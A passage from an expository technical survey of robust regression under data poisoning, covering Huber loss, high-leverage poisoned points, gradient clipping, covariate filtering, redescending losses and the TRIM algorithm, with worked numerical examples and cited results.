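provided that N is at least a constant times d/(1 − ε)². The two factors come from the two halves of the earlier argument. The capped pulls average out to a length of order √(d/N), and the good examples supply a curvature proportional to 1 − ε. With 10 inputs, 10 million examples and 99% of the outputs bad, the bound on the distance is of order 0.1, and it keeps falling as N grows. Against an attacker who sees the data, by contrast, β is not even uniquely determined once half the outputs are bad.

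Tsakonas and colleagues showed in 2014 that Huber regression reaches this error rate, but they needed about d²/(1 − ε)² examples, 100 times as many as d'Orsi and colleagues need when d is 100. Tsakonas and colleagues could establish the curvature only within a distance of about 1/√d from β, whereas d'Orsi and colleagues established it within a fixed distance.

The result does not require Gaussian inputs. For other inputs, d'Orsi and colleagues require that no small group of examples dominates the fit in any direction, and that the noise, including the bad outputs, is symmetric or at least has a median of zero. Symmetry matters for the intercept, the model's constant term, because its input is 1 for every example. A script that only inflates prices therefore always pulls the intercept up, with no downward errors to offset it. A fraudster who can see even one useful input, such as floor area,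 can break the guarantee in the same way.

When the good outputs contain no noise, about d/(1 − ε) examples are enough in principle to find β exactly, but the known fast algorithms need about d/(1 − ε)². That is 100 times as many when only 1% of the outputs are good. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* that the gap is real. They study statistical query algorithms, a broad class of methods that use the data only through approximate averages. Any such algorithm needs either an impractical number of queries or accuracy equivalent to about √d/(1 − ε)² examples. In their hard cases, the bad values lie on an evenly spaced grid, which in averages looks almost exactly like ordinary bell-curve noise. They conjecture that fast algorithms need d/(1 − ε)² examples. When the good outputs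 do contain ordinary noise, every method needs that many, and Huber regression needs no more.

### Curves with no fixed formula

A linear fit uses the whole dataset, so corrupting a share ε of the outputs corrupts only that share of the data used in the fit. Nonparametric regression estimates the curve at each point from nearby examples, without assuming a formula, so an attacker who corrupts a small share of the total can outnumber the honest data near a point.

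Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, analyse this problem for an attacker who knows the true curve, the noise and the method, and can rewrite any εN outputs. Their first estimator takes all the examples within a distance h (the bandwidth) of a point and finds the single value that minimises their weighted Huber loss. This applies the earlier one-number model separately around each point.

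The two-truths argument shows what the best method could achieve. *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (2025) uses two curves that differ only by a bump of height w in one region, so the attacker has to rewrite outputs only there. If the slope of the curve has a limit, the bump can be about as narrow as it is high, so with d inputs it covers a share of the data of order wᵈ. The attacker has to rewrite a share of order w of the outputs in that region, which is a share of order wᵈ⁺¹ of all outputs. An attacker who can rewrite a share ε of all outputs can therefore hide a bump with height of order ε^(1/(d+1)). Ignoring constants, 1% of bad outputs can hide an error of 0.1 with one input and 0.6 with nine, compared with 0.01 in linear regression.

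Zhao and Wan prove that, with a suitable bandwidth, their Huber estimator matches this limit at the worst point of the curve, up to logarithmic factors. Its average squared error is optimal only when there are few corrupted outputs, up to about √N/ln N with one input variable. With more, the attacker's best strategy is to concentrate them in one region. A wider bandwidth brings in enough uncorrupted neighbours to outweigh them, but it also blurs the curve everywhere else.

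In one example, the true curve is a sine wave and the training set has 10,000 points. The attacker places half of the bad outputs around x = 0.25 and half around x = 0.75. With 500 bad outputs, clean points are still the majority near both locations, and the Huber estimate follows the curve well. With 2,000 bad outputs, or 20% of the data, clean points are the minority there, and the estimate has large spikes.

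Zhao and Wan then replace the estimate with the nearest curve that obeys the slope limit L, measuring distance by total absolute difference. This removes spikes, which are steeper than L allows, and the reliable estimates on either side of each spike determine what replaces it. Absolute difference suits this better than squared difference, which would penalise large corrections heavily and so preserve part of each spike. The average squared error of the corrected estimate is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of bad outputs.

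The experiments compared the methods under three attacks, with up to half of the outputs corrupted. The plain Huber estimator did much better than ordinary local averaging under scattered attacks, but only slightly better under an attack on the examples around two random points. The corrected version worked well in every case.

These guarantees need a known limit on the function's slope, light-tailed noise, and inputs that cover the whole region fairly evenly. The last condition is the easiest for an attacker to exploit, because where honest examples are sparse, a few corrupted outputs form a local majority and the guarantee for the worst point becomes meaningless. The correction also takes a lot of computation when there are many input variables, so Zhao and Wan intend it mainly for problems with few.

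### Systems that evolve over time

Engineers often have to learn how a system behaves from one recording of it. Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes*, consider the model

xₜ₊₁ = A·φ(xₜ) + wₜ

where xₜ is the state at time t, φ is a known list of functions of the state, A is the unknown matrix and wₜ is a disturbance. Each state is the output of one step and the input of the next. The recorded states are accurate, and the attacker acts by really pushing the system.

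Kim and Lavaei prove two guarantees for Huber loss over a recording of length T. If independent, zero-mean noise disturbs the system at every step, the error shrinks like 1/√T, the best possible rate. If the system has no noise but an attacker disturbs it at each step with probability p below one half, the error stays below a constant times δ. Absolute loss would recover A exactly in the second case, but it lacks the 1/√T guarantee when there is noise at every step. They recommend the smallest δ for which a fixed share of the noise lies within δ/2 of zero.

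In a simulated system with three state variables, Huber loss came within a constant factor of least squares under constant noise. When an attacker pushed the system 40% of the time, Huber loss did far better than least squares, though absolute loss had no error after 100 steps.

The attacker must not know in advance which steps will be open to attack, and the pushes must have light tails, which rules out a single enormous one. The system must be stable, so that the effect of a push dies away, and the disturbances must vary the state enough to identify all of A. Constant noise must also be symmetric unless the functions in φ are linear. Neither guarantee covers noise and attacks together.

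If the attacker falsifies the recorded states instead, a single false record spoils two examples, because each state is the output of one example and the input of the next. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) studies this case for linear systems, using a filter for extreme values and a penalty that picks out the corrupted steps. It assumes that the attacker chooses when to corrupt the states without looking at the data.

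## Why corrupted inputs defeat Huber regression

The guarantees for corrupted outputs hold only if the inputs are genuine. An attacker who can submit whole records, such as invented house sales, also controls the inputs, and one such record can ruin a Huber fit. An example's pull on a linear model is ψ(rᵢ) · xᵢ, and Huber loss caps only the first factor, at δ in absolute value. The pull can still be as long as δ‖xᵢ‖, where ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of the input, and an attacker who chooses xᵢ can make that as large as they like.

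### One poisoned point on a line

A line through the origin predicts θx for an input x. If we fit it using Huber loss with δ = 1 to ten clean points that all lie at (1, 1), the fitted slope θ is 1.

If an attacker adds one point at x = 1, its pull is at most 1, however extreme its output. Once the slope has fallen to 0.9, each clean point has a residual of 0.1, and the ten together pull back with a strength of 1. The slope therefore can't fall below 0.9 or, by the same argument, rise above 1.1.

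Now suppose the attacker adds the point (20, 0) instead. Its residual at slope θ is 20θ, and its pull is 20 times that, as long as the residual is below the threshold. The pulls cancel when

400θ = 10(1 − θ), which gives θ = 10/410 = 0.024

At this slope the poisoned point has a residual of 0.49 and each clean point has a residual of 0.98. All are below the threshold, so Huber loss gives every point full weight and produces the same fit as least squares. An analyst looking for large residuals would suspect the clean points rather than the poisoned one.

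The table compares this with other positions for the poisoned point. The last column shows the result when training also caps the length of each example's pull at 1, a fix discussed below.

| Poisoned point | Least squares | Huber (δ = 1) | Huber, each pull clipped to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| (1, −1000) | −90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (5, 0) | 0.286 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (10, 0) | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.9 |
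| (20, 0) | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.9 |
| (20, −2000) | −97.5 | −99.98 | 0.9 |

In the last row, Huber loss does slightly worse than least squares. The poisoned point lies on a line of slope −100. Under squared loss, each clean point pulls the fit away from that line in proportion to its residual, which is close to 100. Huber loss caps that pull at 1.

The leverage of a point is how far the least-squares prediction there moves when the point's own output moves by one unit. For a line through the origin, it equals x² divided by the sum of all the squared inputs. The poisoned point at x = 20 has leverage 400/410 = 0.976 and each clean point has leverage 0.002, so the least-squares line passes close to the poisoned point whatever its output.

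High-leverage points can be useful when they are genuine. A genuine point near (20, 20) would make the slope estimate about six times more precise than it is with the ten clean points alone, because output noise at such a distant point barely changes the slope. A defence that discards every unusual input also discards the most informative genuine data.

### Breakdown in regression

The Huber estimate of a centre has a breakdown point of 1/2, but this protection does not carry over to regression. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) gives a breakdown point of 1/n for regression M-estimators with a convex loss, where n is the number of examples, so one bad example can make the fitted parameters arbitrarily large. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* calls this result classical and rather pessimistic, and notes that it also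 covers absolute loss.

In Huber regression, the gradients of the clean examples can add up to a length of at most δ times the sum of the lengths of their inputs. The attacker picks an input x₀ longer than that sum of lengths, and any output y₀. At the fitted parameters all the gradients cancel, so the poisoned example's gradient must be shorter than its maximum of δ‖x₀‖, which the clean examples could not cancel. Its residual must then be below δ. The fitted model therefore predicts a value within δ of y₀ at x₀, and as the attacker raises y₀, the parameters have to grow without limit.

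With a million examples and standard normal inputs, the honest examples' gradients can total at most about 0.8 million times δ in any one direction, so a single poisoned example would need an input about 800,000 standard deviations long to outweigh them. If the attacker controls 1% of the data, each poisoned input needs a length of about 79 standard deviations.

The number of observations an attacker must move to shift an estimate by a given amount is a finer measure of robustness than the breakdown point. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) derives a formula for this number for convex M-estimators of a single centre, using only the sorted observations and ψ. For the five values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 with δ = 2, moving one value can shift the Huber estimate by 1, and moving two can shift it by 2.5. In regression with unrestricted inputs, moving one example can shift the estimate by any amount.

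Some regression methods do have a high breakdown point. *Multivariate MM-estimators with auxiliary Scale for Linear Models with Structured Covariance Matrices* (2025) gives conditions under which the breakdown point of one family, MM-estimators, approaches one half in large samples. These methods use non-convex losses, so finding the best fit is harder.

### How much poison a target model needs

An attacker usually has a particular wrong model in mind and wants to know how much poison it takes to produce it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, answer this for a range of losses. Let w be the parameters the attacker wants, g(w) the average gradient of the clean examples at w, and h(w) the average gradient of the poisoned examples there. The target w is reachable with a poisoned share ε if the attacker can choose the poison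 so that

(1 − ε) · g(w) + ε · h(w) = 0

If this condition holds and the loss is convex, w minimises the total loss, so training on the mixed data leads to w or to another model with the same total loss. For non-convex losses, the condition means only that training would stay at w if it got there.

Linear models allow a simpler test. For each example, let

S = (w · x) · ℓ′(w · x, y)

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss as the prediction changes. S measures how strongly the example pulls the parameters toward or away from zero along the line through w. Let G be the average of S over the clean data, and let a and b be the lowest and highest values of S that any allowed example can have. The theorem covers an attacker who may use any mixture of allowed examples, and it assumes that G is not zero. The target is then reachable if and only if

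ε > max{ G/(G − a), −G/(b − G) }

with equality also allowed when some example attains the relevant extreme. If G is positive, the condition says that the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, ε/(1 − ε), must exceed G/|a|.

One half of the proof takes the inner product of the balance equation with w. The clean data contribute (1 − ε)G, so the poisoned data must contribute −(1 − ε)G, and their contribution always lies between εa and εb. In the other half, the attacker places all the poisoned inputs along the direction of g(w). Every poisoned pull is then parallel to the clean pull, so the attacker only has to match a single number to cancel it.

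For least squares, S can be any number, so a and b are infinite and the threshold is zero. Any share of poison, however small, can produce any target. Lu and colleagues ran an attack on a small synthetic regression problem, and it reached the target at every share of poison they tried. With less poison, the attack placed the poisoned points further from the clean data.

Logistic regression, the standard linear method for classifying into two categories, behaves differently. Write t for the score that the target model gives to an example's recorded label, so that t is positive when the model agrees with the label. Then

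S = −t / (1 + eᵗ)

This has no upper limit, but it never falls below −0.28. The minimum occurs at t = 1.28, where the target model gives the recorded label a probability of 78%. For a positive G, the attacker therefore needs

ε/(1 − ε) ≥ G / 0.28

or about 3.6G poisoned examples for every clean one. The limit exists because a label has only two possible values. In regression, an attacker who lengthens an input can move the output too, and so keep the slope of the loss at full strength. In classification, a longer input with a label that the target model agrees with makes that model more confident, and the slope of the logistic loss then falls exponentially.

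Lu and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three training points. An attacker needs about two-thirds as many poisoned examples as clean ones to double the parameters of the clean fit. Any positive amount of poisoned data is enough to halve the parameters if the poisoned input vectors can be long.

The threshold applies to one exact set of parameters, and an attacker who only wants poor accuracy can often get it with much less poison. In an attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the target was a logistic regression model with 21% accuracy, compared with 92% for the clean model. The two-class formula gives a threshold of 1.15 poisoned examples per clean one, and the proven threshold for ten classes is roughly a quarter of that. Yet 0.1 poisoned examples per clean one lowered accuracy by 64 points. This is partly because scaling down all the parameters of a linear model lowers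 its threshold without changing its classifications. With 0.03 poisoned examples per clean one, the attack lowered accuracy by 23 points using the original target and by 44 points using the same target with all its parameters halved.

### What a limit on the inputs changes

Lu and colleagues do not use Huber loss as an example, but their result applies to it directly. For Huber loss, S = t · ψ(t − y), where t = w · x. An attacker can make t as large as needed and choose y so that ψ is δ or −δ, so S can again take any value. If inputs are unbounded, any share of poison can therefore produce any target, as with least squares.

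If the inputs have a maximum length B, the reachability condition gives an exact threshold for Huber regression. (This is a derivation from their definition, since they do not state it.) With free outputs, a poisoned example's gradient can be any vector of length up to δB and nothing longer, and the same is true of an average of such gradients. The poison can therefore cancel the clean pull if and only if

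ε/(1 − ε) ≥ ‖g(w)‖ / (δB)

The slope example is consistent with this. With B = 1 and one poison for ten clean points, the attacker can reach only slopes where the average clean pull is at most 0.1, which are those from 0.9 to 1.1. With B = 20 the limit rises to 2, and because the average clean pull never exceeds 1, the attacker can reach every slope.

A more typical case has d independent standard normal inputs. Far from the true parameters, nearly every honest residual is past the threshold, and the average honest pull has length 0.8δ. An attacker can then push the fit arbitrarily far once ε/(1 − ε) exceeds 0.8/B. Honest inputs have a length of about √d, so the limit B has to be at least about √d to avoid excluding much of the honest data. With 100 features and B = 12, the breakdown point is 6%.

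Smaller shares of poison are also more harmful than false outputs alone. The earlier argument for the shift, with poisoned inputs of length B all pointing the same way, gives

b ≈ ε · δ · B / ((1 − ε) · s)

where s is again the share of honest residuals inside the threshold. With 100 features, B = 12, δ = 1.345σ and 1% poison, the parameters move by 0.20σ. If the attacker could only falsify the outputs of a random 1% of the examples, they would move by 0.013σ.

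A range check on the inputs is therefore worth having, though it still allows considerable damage. Lu and colleagues tested one on MNIST, again with logistic regression. Forcing the poisoned images into the range of the clean ones cut the loss of accuracy from 23 points to 11 with 0.03 poisoned examples per clean one, and from 64 to 27 with 0.1.

### Limiting the whole pull

Since the pull is a product of two factors, the natural repair is to limit the product. Statisticians call methods that do this bounded-influence or generalised M-estimators, and Colin Mallows of Bell Laboratories proposed an early version in 1975. In Mallows's form each example has an additional weight that depends only on its input:

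pull = v(xᵢ) · ψ(rᵢ) · xᵢ

If the weight v(x) shrinks at least as fast as 1/‖x‖, a point's pull on the fit is bounded. But the weight also discounts clean points with unusual inputs, however well they fit.

Per-example gradient clipping is a more recent way to limit the product. Before each update, training replaces the gradient gᵢ of each example by

gᵢ · min(1, c/‖gᵢ‖)

so that no gradient is longer than c. For a linear model with Huber loss, this turns out to be the same as giving each example its own threshold:

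δᵢ = min(δ, c/‖xᵢ‖)

The clipped gradient is ψ(rᵢ) · xᵢ with ψ capped at a per-point threshold δᵢ instead of δ. Training therefore still minimises a sum of Huber losses, which is convex. Clipping the gradient of squared loss gives a Huber loss with threshold c/‖xᵢ‖. A clean point with a long input keeps its full weight as long as its residual is small enough, which is an advantage over Mallows's weights.

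In the slope example with c = 1, the poison at x = 20 has a threshold of 1/20. Its pull is then at most 1, the same as that of a poison at x = 1, so the attacker gains nothing from the larger input. The slope returns to 0.9.

Training must clip each example's gradient separately. Many training programs clip only the average gradient of a batch, to keep the steps from getting too large. If the batch here is the whole dataset, this shortens the steps but doesn't change where the total gradient is zero, so the slope still ends at 0.024.

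The length of a gradient also depends on the units of the inputs. Measuring floor area in square feet instead of square metres multiplies that input by about eleven, so training clips different examples. An analyst can rescale the inputs first, but needs an estimate of their spread that the poisoned data can't distort.

With many features, clipping has a weakness that the slope example does not show. An attacker can give every poisoned input an ordinary length but point all of them in the same direction. Each then pulls with the full strength c in that direction, while an honest example, whose input points in a random direction, pulls back with about 0.8c/√d on average, even at its strongest. The fit breaks down once

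ε/(1 − ε) > 0.8/√d

which is 7% of the data with 100 features and 0.8% with 10,000. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* cites a result of Maronna and colleagues with the same dependence on dimension: for M-estimators with nonconvex losses and Gaussian inputs, the breakdown point falls in proportion to 1/√d.

Clipping treats each gradient separately, but a defence can instead use all of them together. Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, keep an ordinary loss and replace the average gradient at each step with a robust estimate. They divide the examples into groups, average the gradients within each group, and take the geometric median of those averages, the point with the smallest total distance to them. They mainly study honest data with heavy tails, though an appendix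 also covers Huber's mixture. For linear regression, this kind of training reaches the usual √(d/n) error after about log n steps.

Sever, a defence by Diakonikolas and colleagues, removes the examples whose gradients stand out most along the direction in which the gradients vary most. Lu and colleagues tested their attack against it on MNIST. With 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, Sever reduced the drop in accuracy from 23 points to 13. With 10 for every 100, it reduced the drop only from 64 points to 60.

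### Filtering the inputs

When many poisoned inputs of ordinary length point the same way, they detectably raise the variance of the data in that direction. With 100 features, poisoning 1% of the data with such inputs of length 10 raises this variance from 1 to about 2. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* uses this increase to make Huber regression safe against an attacker who can replace whole examples. The paper quotes Huber's textbook, which attributes breakdown in regression to gross outliers in the inputs and argues that statisticians should separate a sizeable minority group from the rest instead of suppressing it.

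The procedure is as follows:

1. Pair up the examples, subtract one member of each pair from the other, inputs and outputs alike, and divide by √2. The differences follow the same linear model, and their noise is symmetric even if the original noise was not.
2. Find the direction in which the inputs vary most. Remove some examples at random, with a higher chance of removal for those that lie far out in that direction.
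3. Repeat step 2 until the inputs no longer vary too much in any direction.
4. Run ordinary Huber regression on what is left.

The random removal also discards some honest examples, but each round is more likely to remove outliers, and the total number of honest examples lost stays at a small multiple of the number of bad ones. Taking differences in the first step can also nearly double the poisoned share, because a difference is corrupt if either of its two examples is.

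A bound on the variance limits the poison's combined pull, even though some of the poison survives. Suppose a share ε of the remaining examples is poison, and the average squared size of the inputs in any direction is at most U. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the poison adds at most

δ · √(ε · U)

to the average pull in that direction. This bound does not grow with the number of features.

It also explains why the error rate depends on what the analyst knows about the honest inputs. If the analyst knows their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction, the filter can detect a small excess of variance. For Gaussian inputs, the surviving poison can then account for only about ε·log(1/ε) of the variance. Substituting this for U gives the error of order ε√log(1/ε) stated earlier. For heavier-tailed inputs with only k bounded moments (k at least 4), the error is of order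 ε^(1−1/k), which is ε^(3/4) in the worst case, k = 4.

If the analyst knows only that the variance in every direction is between 1/2 and 2, a variance of 1.5 could be natural or due to poison. The filter has to accept it, and the error term rises to √ε. For Gaussian inputs and 1% poison, this is 0.1 instead of 0.02, ignoring constants. Earlier work by Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart suggests that no efficient method can do much better without about d² examples, or a million for 1,000 features.

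The guarantees rest on further assumptions:

- The poisoned share must be below some small constant, and the analyst must know an upper limit on it to set the filter.
- The honest noise must be independent of the inputs.
- The number of examples must be at least of order d·log d.

The paper also proves that the error does not depend on ε if the attacker replaces inputs without looking at the noise and the outputs still follow the true linear model. Such examples are the harmless kind of leverage point.

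The paper's simulation had 40 features and 200 examples, 20 of which were corrupted. All 20 corrupted examples had an output of 200, and 10 of them also had an input with every entry equal to 10. The true parameter vector had norm 1. Both the inputs and the noise had heavy tails, δ was 0.5, and the filter removed 30 examples. Over 50,000 runs, filtering greatly reduced the error of Huber regression and of least trimmed squares, which fits only the examples with the smallest residuals. The error of ordinary least squares was never below 18 and reached 150.

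A simple length check would have removed these poisoned inputs, because an input with 40 entries of 10 has length 63, far more than a typical honest one. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter handles aligned inputs of ordinary length, and the case for the filter there rests on the theorems. The simulation did, however, test how the filter and Huber loss divide the work. The filter could not detect the ten examples with false outputs and honest inputs, so Huber loss had to limit their effect.

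### False examples with ordinary inputs

Neither clipping nor filtering helps much when false examples have inputs similar to those of clean examples and outputs that are only moderately wrong. Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, studied this case using real data on concrete. They trained models to predict the strength of concrete that had cured for 28 days, but contaminated the training data with weaker concrete that had cured for at most 7 days. They removed the curing time from the inputs, so no record directly showed which group it belonged to. Small neural networks trained with squared loss and with Huber loss did about equally badly, with test errors of 0.76 and 0.77 at 60% contamination. Tukey's biweight, a redescending loss, did worse, with an error of 0.95, because the contamination inflated its estimate of the noise.

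No robust loss could be expected to handle a share of 60%, but clusters of outliers also defeated Huber loss in a simpler test by Gligić and Farahi. Over 200 simulated datasets with a true slope of 2, the average fitted slope was 0.92 for least squares, 1.32 for Huber regression and 1.45 for Tukey's biweight.

The paper's own method requires someone to check a random sample of the records and mark which ones are genuine. It uses that sample to correct the rough scores an automatic classifier gives to all the records, then fits the model so that its predictions match the distribution of the genuine data. In the simulated datasets, the slope it estimated averaged 2.00. In the concrete experiment, with a fifth of the training records checked, its test error at 60% contamination was 0.58.

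## Losses that ignore or remove large errors

Under Huber loss, an example with an absurd output still pulls on the fit with strength δ. Other methods let the pull shrink towards zero as the residual grows, or drop the examples with the largest residuals. Both can eliminate the effect of crude poison, but they make the total loss non-convex, so training can settle on a poisoned fit even when a much better one exists.

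### Redescending losses

Under a redescending loss, an example's pull rises with its residual up to a peak, then falls. The list below gives three common redescending losses, where c is a constant that sets the scale.

| Loss | ρ(r) | Weight w(r) |
|---|---|---|
| Tukey's biweight | (c²/6) · [1 − (1 − r²/c²)³] for residuals up to c, then c²/6 | (1 − r²/c²)² for residuals up to c, then 0 |
| Welsch | (c²/2) · [1 − exp(−r²/c²)] | exp(−r²/c²) |
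| Cauchy | (c²/2) · log(1 + r²/c²) | 1 / (1 + r²/c²) |

The pull ψ(r) is again r times the weight. The next table gives its size for residuals measured in units of σ, with the constants that make each estimate 95% efficient on normal data.

| Residual | Huber (k = 1.345) | Tukey (c = 4.685) | Welsch (c = 2.985) | Cauchy (c = 2.385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.345 | 1.34 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
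| 3 | 1.345 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.345 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.345 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.345 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.06 |

Tukey's biweight, the default in SAS's robust regression software (*Weights for residuals in robust regression*, SAS, 2022), gives no weight to an example more than 4.685σ from the fit. The Welsch weight never reaches zero, but it is negligible by 10σ. The Cauchy pull, ψ(r), fades more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the residual. In regression, the full pull is ψ(r) · x. If an attacker submits a point (x, 0) with a very large x, the residual at slope θ is θx, and the full Cauchy pull levels off at c²/θ instead of vanishing.

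Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Redescending Regression with q-Polynomial Losses*, connect the Cauchy loss to squared loss through the family

log(1 + u² + u⁴/2! + … + u^(2q)/q!)

where u is the residual divided by the scale. With q = 1 this is the Cauchy loss, and as q grows it approaches squared loss. A larger q uses clean data more efficiently but makes the estimated scale easier to corrupt. For a fixed set of parameters, very large errors can inflate the scale without limit once they make up more than 1/(2q) of the data, which is half for the Cauchy loss and a tenth for q = 5. An inflated scale makes the poison's residuals look small, as happened to Tukey's biweight in Gligić and Farahi's concrete experiment.

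### What the poisoner loses, and keeps

In the earlier example with honest values 8 to 12, a false value of 100 moved the Huber estimate from 10 to 10.5. With Tukey's biweight and the matching constant c = 7, the estimate stays at exactly 10 because the false value has no pull. If the attacker submits 12.5 instead, the Tukey estimate moves to 10.45, close to the 10.5 that Huber loss gave for 100. The most harmful value is about 13.7, which moves the Tukey estimate to 10.53 because the pull is strongest at that residual.

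In a large dataset where the clean values are normally distributed and a tenth of all values are poisoned, the worst possible shift is about 0.20σ for Tukey's biweight with c = 4.685, slightly more than the 0.18σ for Huber loss. The attacker causes the biweight's worst shift by placing the poison about 2.3σ from the true centre. Redescending losses therefore help against attackers who are careless or don't know the loss, but they give no better worst-case protection than Huber loss.

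Theory for the Welsch loss in regression leads to a similar conclusion. Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2024), in *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination*, study an attacker who sees all the data and can change some of the outputs. For light-tailed noise, their error bound grows with the poisoned share ε at the same rate as Huber regression's, up to a logarithmic factor. But if every false output is far enough off, the ε term disappears and the bound is the same as for clean data. This requires very large errors, above about √(dN) standard deviations for d inputs and N examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, that is 1,000 standard deviations. Hammouda et al. say this condition could be relaxed.

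There is also evidence that these losses do better on outliers that no attacker placed. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) reports a lower estimation error for Tukey's loss than for the Huber, Cauchy and squared losses, with tuned regularisation and a single noise model.

### Two minima in the slope example

In the earlier slope example, with ten clean points at (1, 1) and one poisoned point at (20, 0), least squares and Huber loss both gave a slope of 0.024. Tukey's biweight with c = 3.5, which corresponds to the earlier δ = 1, has two local minima:

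| Slope | Residual of each clean point | Residual of the poison | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 2.04 |
| 0.021 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 4.51 |

The slope of 1 has the lower loss, so it is the global minimum. But iteratively reweighted least squares does not reach it when started from the least-squares fit. At a slope of 0.024, the poison has the smallest residual, so it receives a weight of 0.96 while each clean point receives 0.85. Refitting with these weights moves the slope slightly further from 1, and it settles at 0.021. The same procedure converges to 1 from any starting slope above about 0.14.

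Hammouda and colleagues show in simulations that larger outliers make the region of local minima wider and move it further from the global minimum. But they prove that, with high probability, the Welsch loss is convex within a fixed distance of the true parameters. Their method therefore starts with a least-absolute-deviations fit, which minimises the sum of |r|, and then searches for the nearest minimum of the Welsch loss. The first fit is a convex problem, and if the inputs are not poisoned, its solution lies inside the region where the Welsch loss is convex.

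The guarantee holds only if the inputs are unpoisoned or a filter has already cleaned them. In the slope example, the least-absolute-deviations fit is 0, because the poison pulls on the fit with strength 20 and the ten clean points together pull with only 10. A search that starts from this fit ends at the wrong minimum.

Another approach is to change the loss gradually. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for estimating the effects of different doses, starts with a scale so large that the Welsch loss is almost quadratic, then shrinks the scale step by step. This technique, called graduated non-convexity, is meant to find the overall trend before rejecting outliers. It works if the trend it finds first is roughly right. In the slope example, the almost quadratic loss gives 0.024, and the procedure rejects the clean points as the scale shrinks.

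### Least trimmed squares and the TRIM algorithm

Least trimmed squares ranks examples by their squared residuals instead of using a fixed scale c. It minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, where the analyst chooses h. The examples it keeps contribute to the gradient as they would under squared loss, and the rest contribute nothing.

Jagielski and colleagues adapted this idea to poisoning, with an optional penalty on large parameters, and called the algorithm TRIM. Suppose the training set has N examples, of which n are clean and p are poisoned. Let α = p/n, which is slightly larger than the contamination fraction ε = p/N. TRIM looks for the parameters θ and the set of n examples that together give the smallest loss. Checking every possible set is infeasible, so the algorithm alternates between the two:

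1. Pick n of the N examples at random.
2. Fit the model to them in the usual way.
3. Compute the residuals of all N examples and keep the n with the smallest.
4. Refit the model to those n examples and record the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the recorded loss stops changing, then return the last fit.

An example dropped in one round can return in the next. Step 3 finds the best set for the current parameters and step 4 finds the best parameters for the current set, so neither step can raise the loss. Because there are finitely many sets, the loss must eventually stop falling, and the algorithm always stops. In Jagielski and colleagues' tests, it took a few dozen rounds at most.

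Stopping doesn't mean that the algorithm has found the best answer. In the slope example N is 11 and n is 10. Suppose the current fit is the poisoned slope of 0.024. The poison has the smallest residual there, so step 3 keeps it and drops a clean point. The refit gives

θ = 9/(9 + 400) = 0.022

The next round keeps an equivalent set, and the algorithm stops with a total squared error of 8.8. If it had dropped the poison, the slope would have been 1 and the error 0.

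TRIM starts from a random set, so the outcome here depends on which points it draws first. With probability 1/11, the first ten points leave out the poison. The first fit then has slope 1, and the poison stays out because its residual is 20. If the first ten points include the poison, the algorithm ends with a slope of 0.022.

### What the theorem about TRIM covers

Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee with no assumptions about the data or the attack, except that α is below 1. Let θ* be the parameters that ordinary training would find on the clean data, and let θ̂ be the parameters at the global minimum of the trimmed problem. Then there is a set D′ of (1 − α)n clean examples such that

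MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) · L(clean data, θ*)

MSE is the mean squared error and L is the training loss, including any penalty. For α = 0.2 the factor is 1.25.

The proof compares the global minimum with one possible solution, which keeps exactly the n clean examples and uses θ*. The loss at the global minimum can't be higher than the loss of that solution, L(clean data, θ*). The n examples kept at the minimum include at most αn poisoned ones, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. The squared errors on those clean examples add up to no more than the total for all n. Dividing by (1 − α)n instead of n gives the factor 1/(1 − α), which equals 1 + α/(1 − α).

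The theorem applies to θ̂, the global minimum, but TRIM may stop elsewhere. In the slope example, α is 0.1 and the clean fit has a loss of 0, so the theorem correctly implies that the global minimum has slope 1, yet TRIM can still return a slope of 0.022. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM finds only a local minimum, and they rely on experiments to show that it is usually a good one.

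The theorem also guarantees a good fit to only most of the clean data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 genuine house sales, 50 of them on a flood plain, where prices are much lower. The model has a separate parameter for the flood plain. An attacker adds 50 false flood-plain sales, each priced almost exactly as the model would price the same house on dry land. TRIM, correctly set to drop 50 examples, gets a lower loss by dropping the genuine flood-plain sales than by dropping the false ones, because the false sales contain almost no noise. The global minimum is then a model with no discount for flood risk. The theorem still holds, because this model fits the other 950 genuine sales well.

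### Better starting points

The simplest remedy for a bad start is to run the algorithm many times from different random sets and keep the result with the lowest loss. In the slope example, 32 runs would have a 95% chance of including a good one.

On larger datasets a random set of n examples will almost always contain some poison, so it is better to start from very small sets. Fitting d parameters takes only d examples, and the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − ε)ᵈ. The number of tries that gives a 99% chance of at least one clean set is

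log(0.01) / log(1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ)

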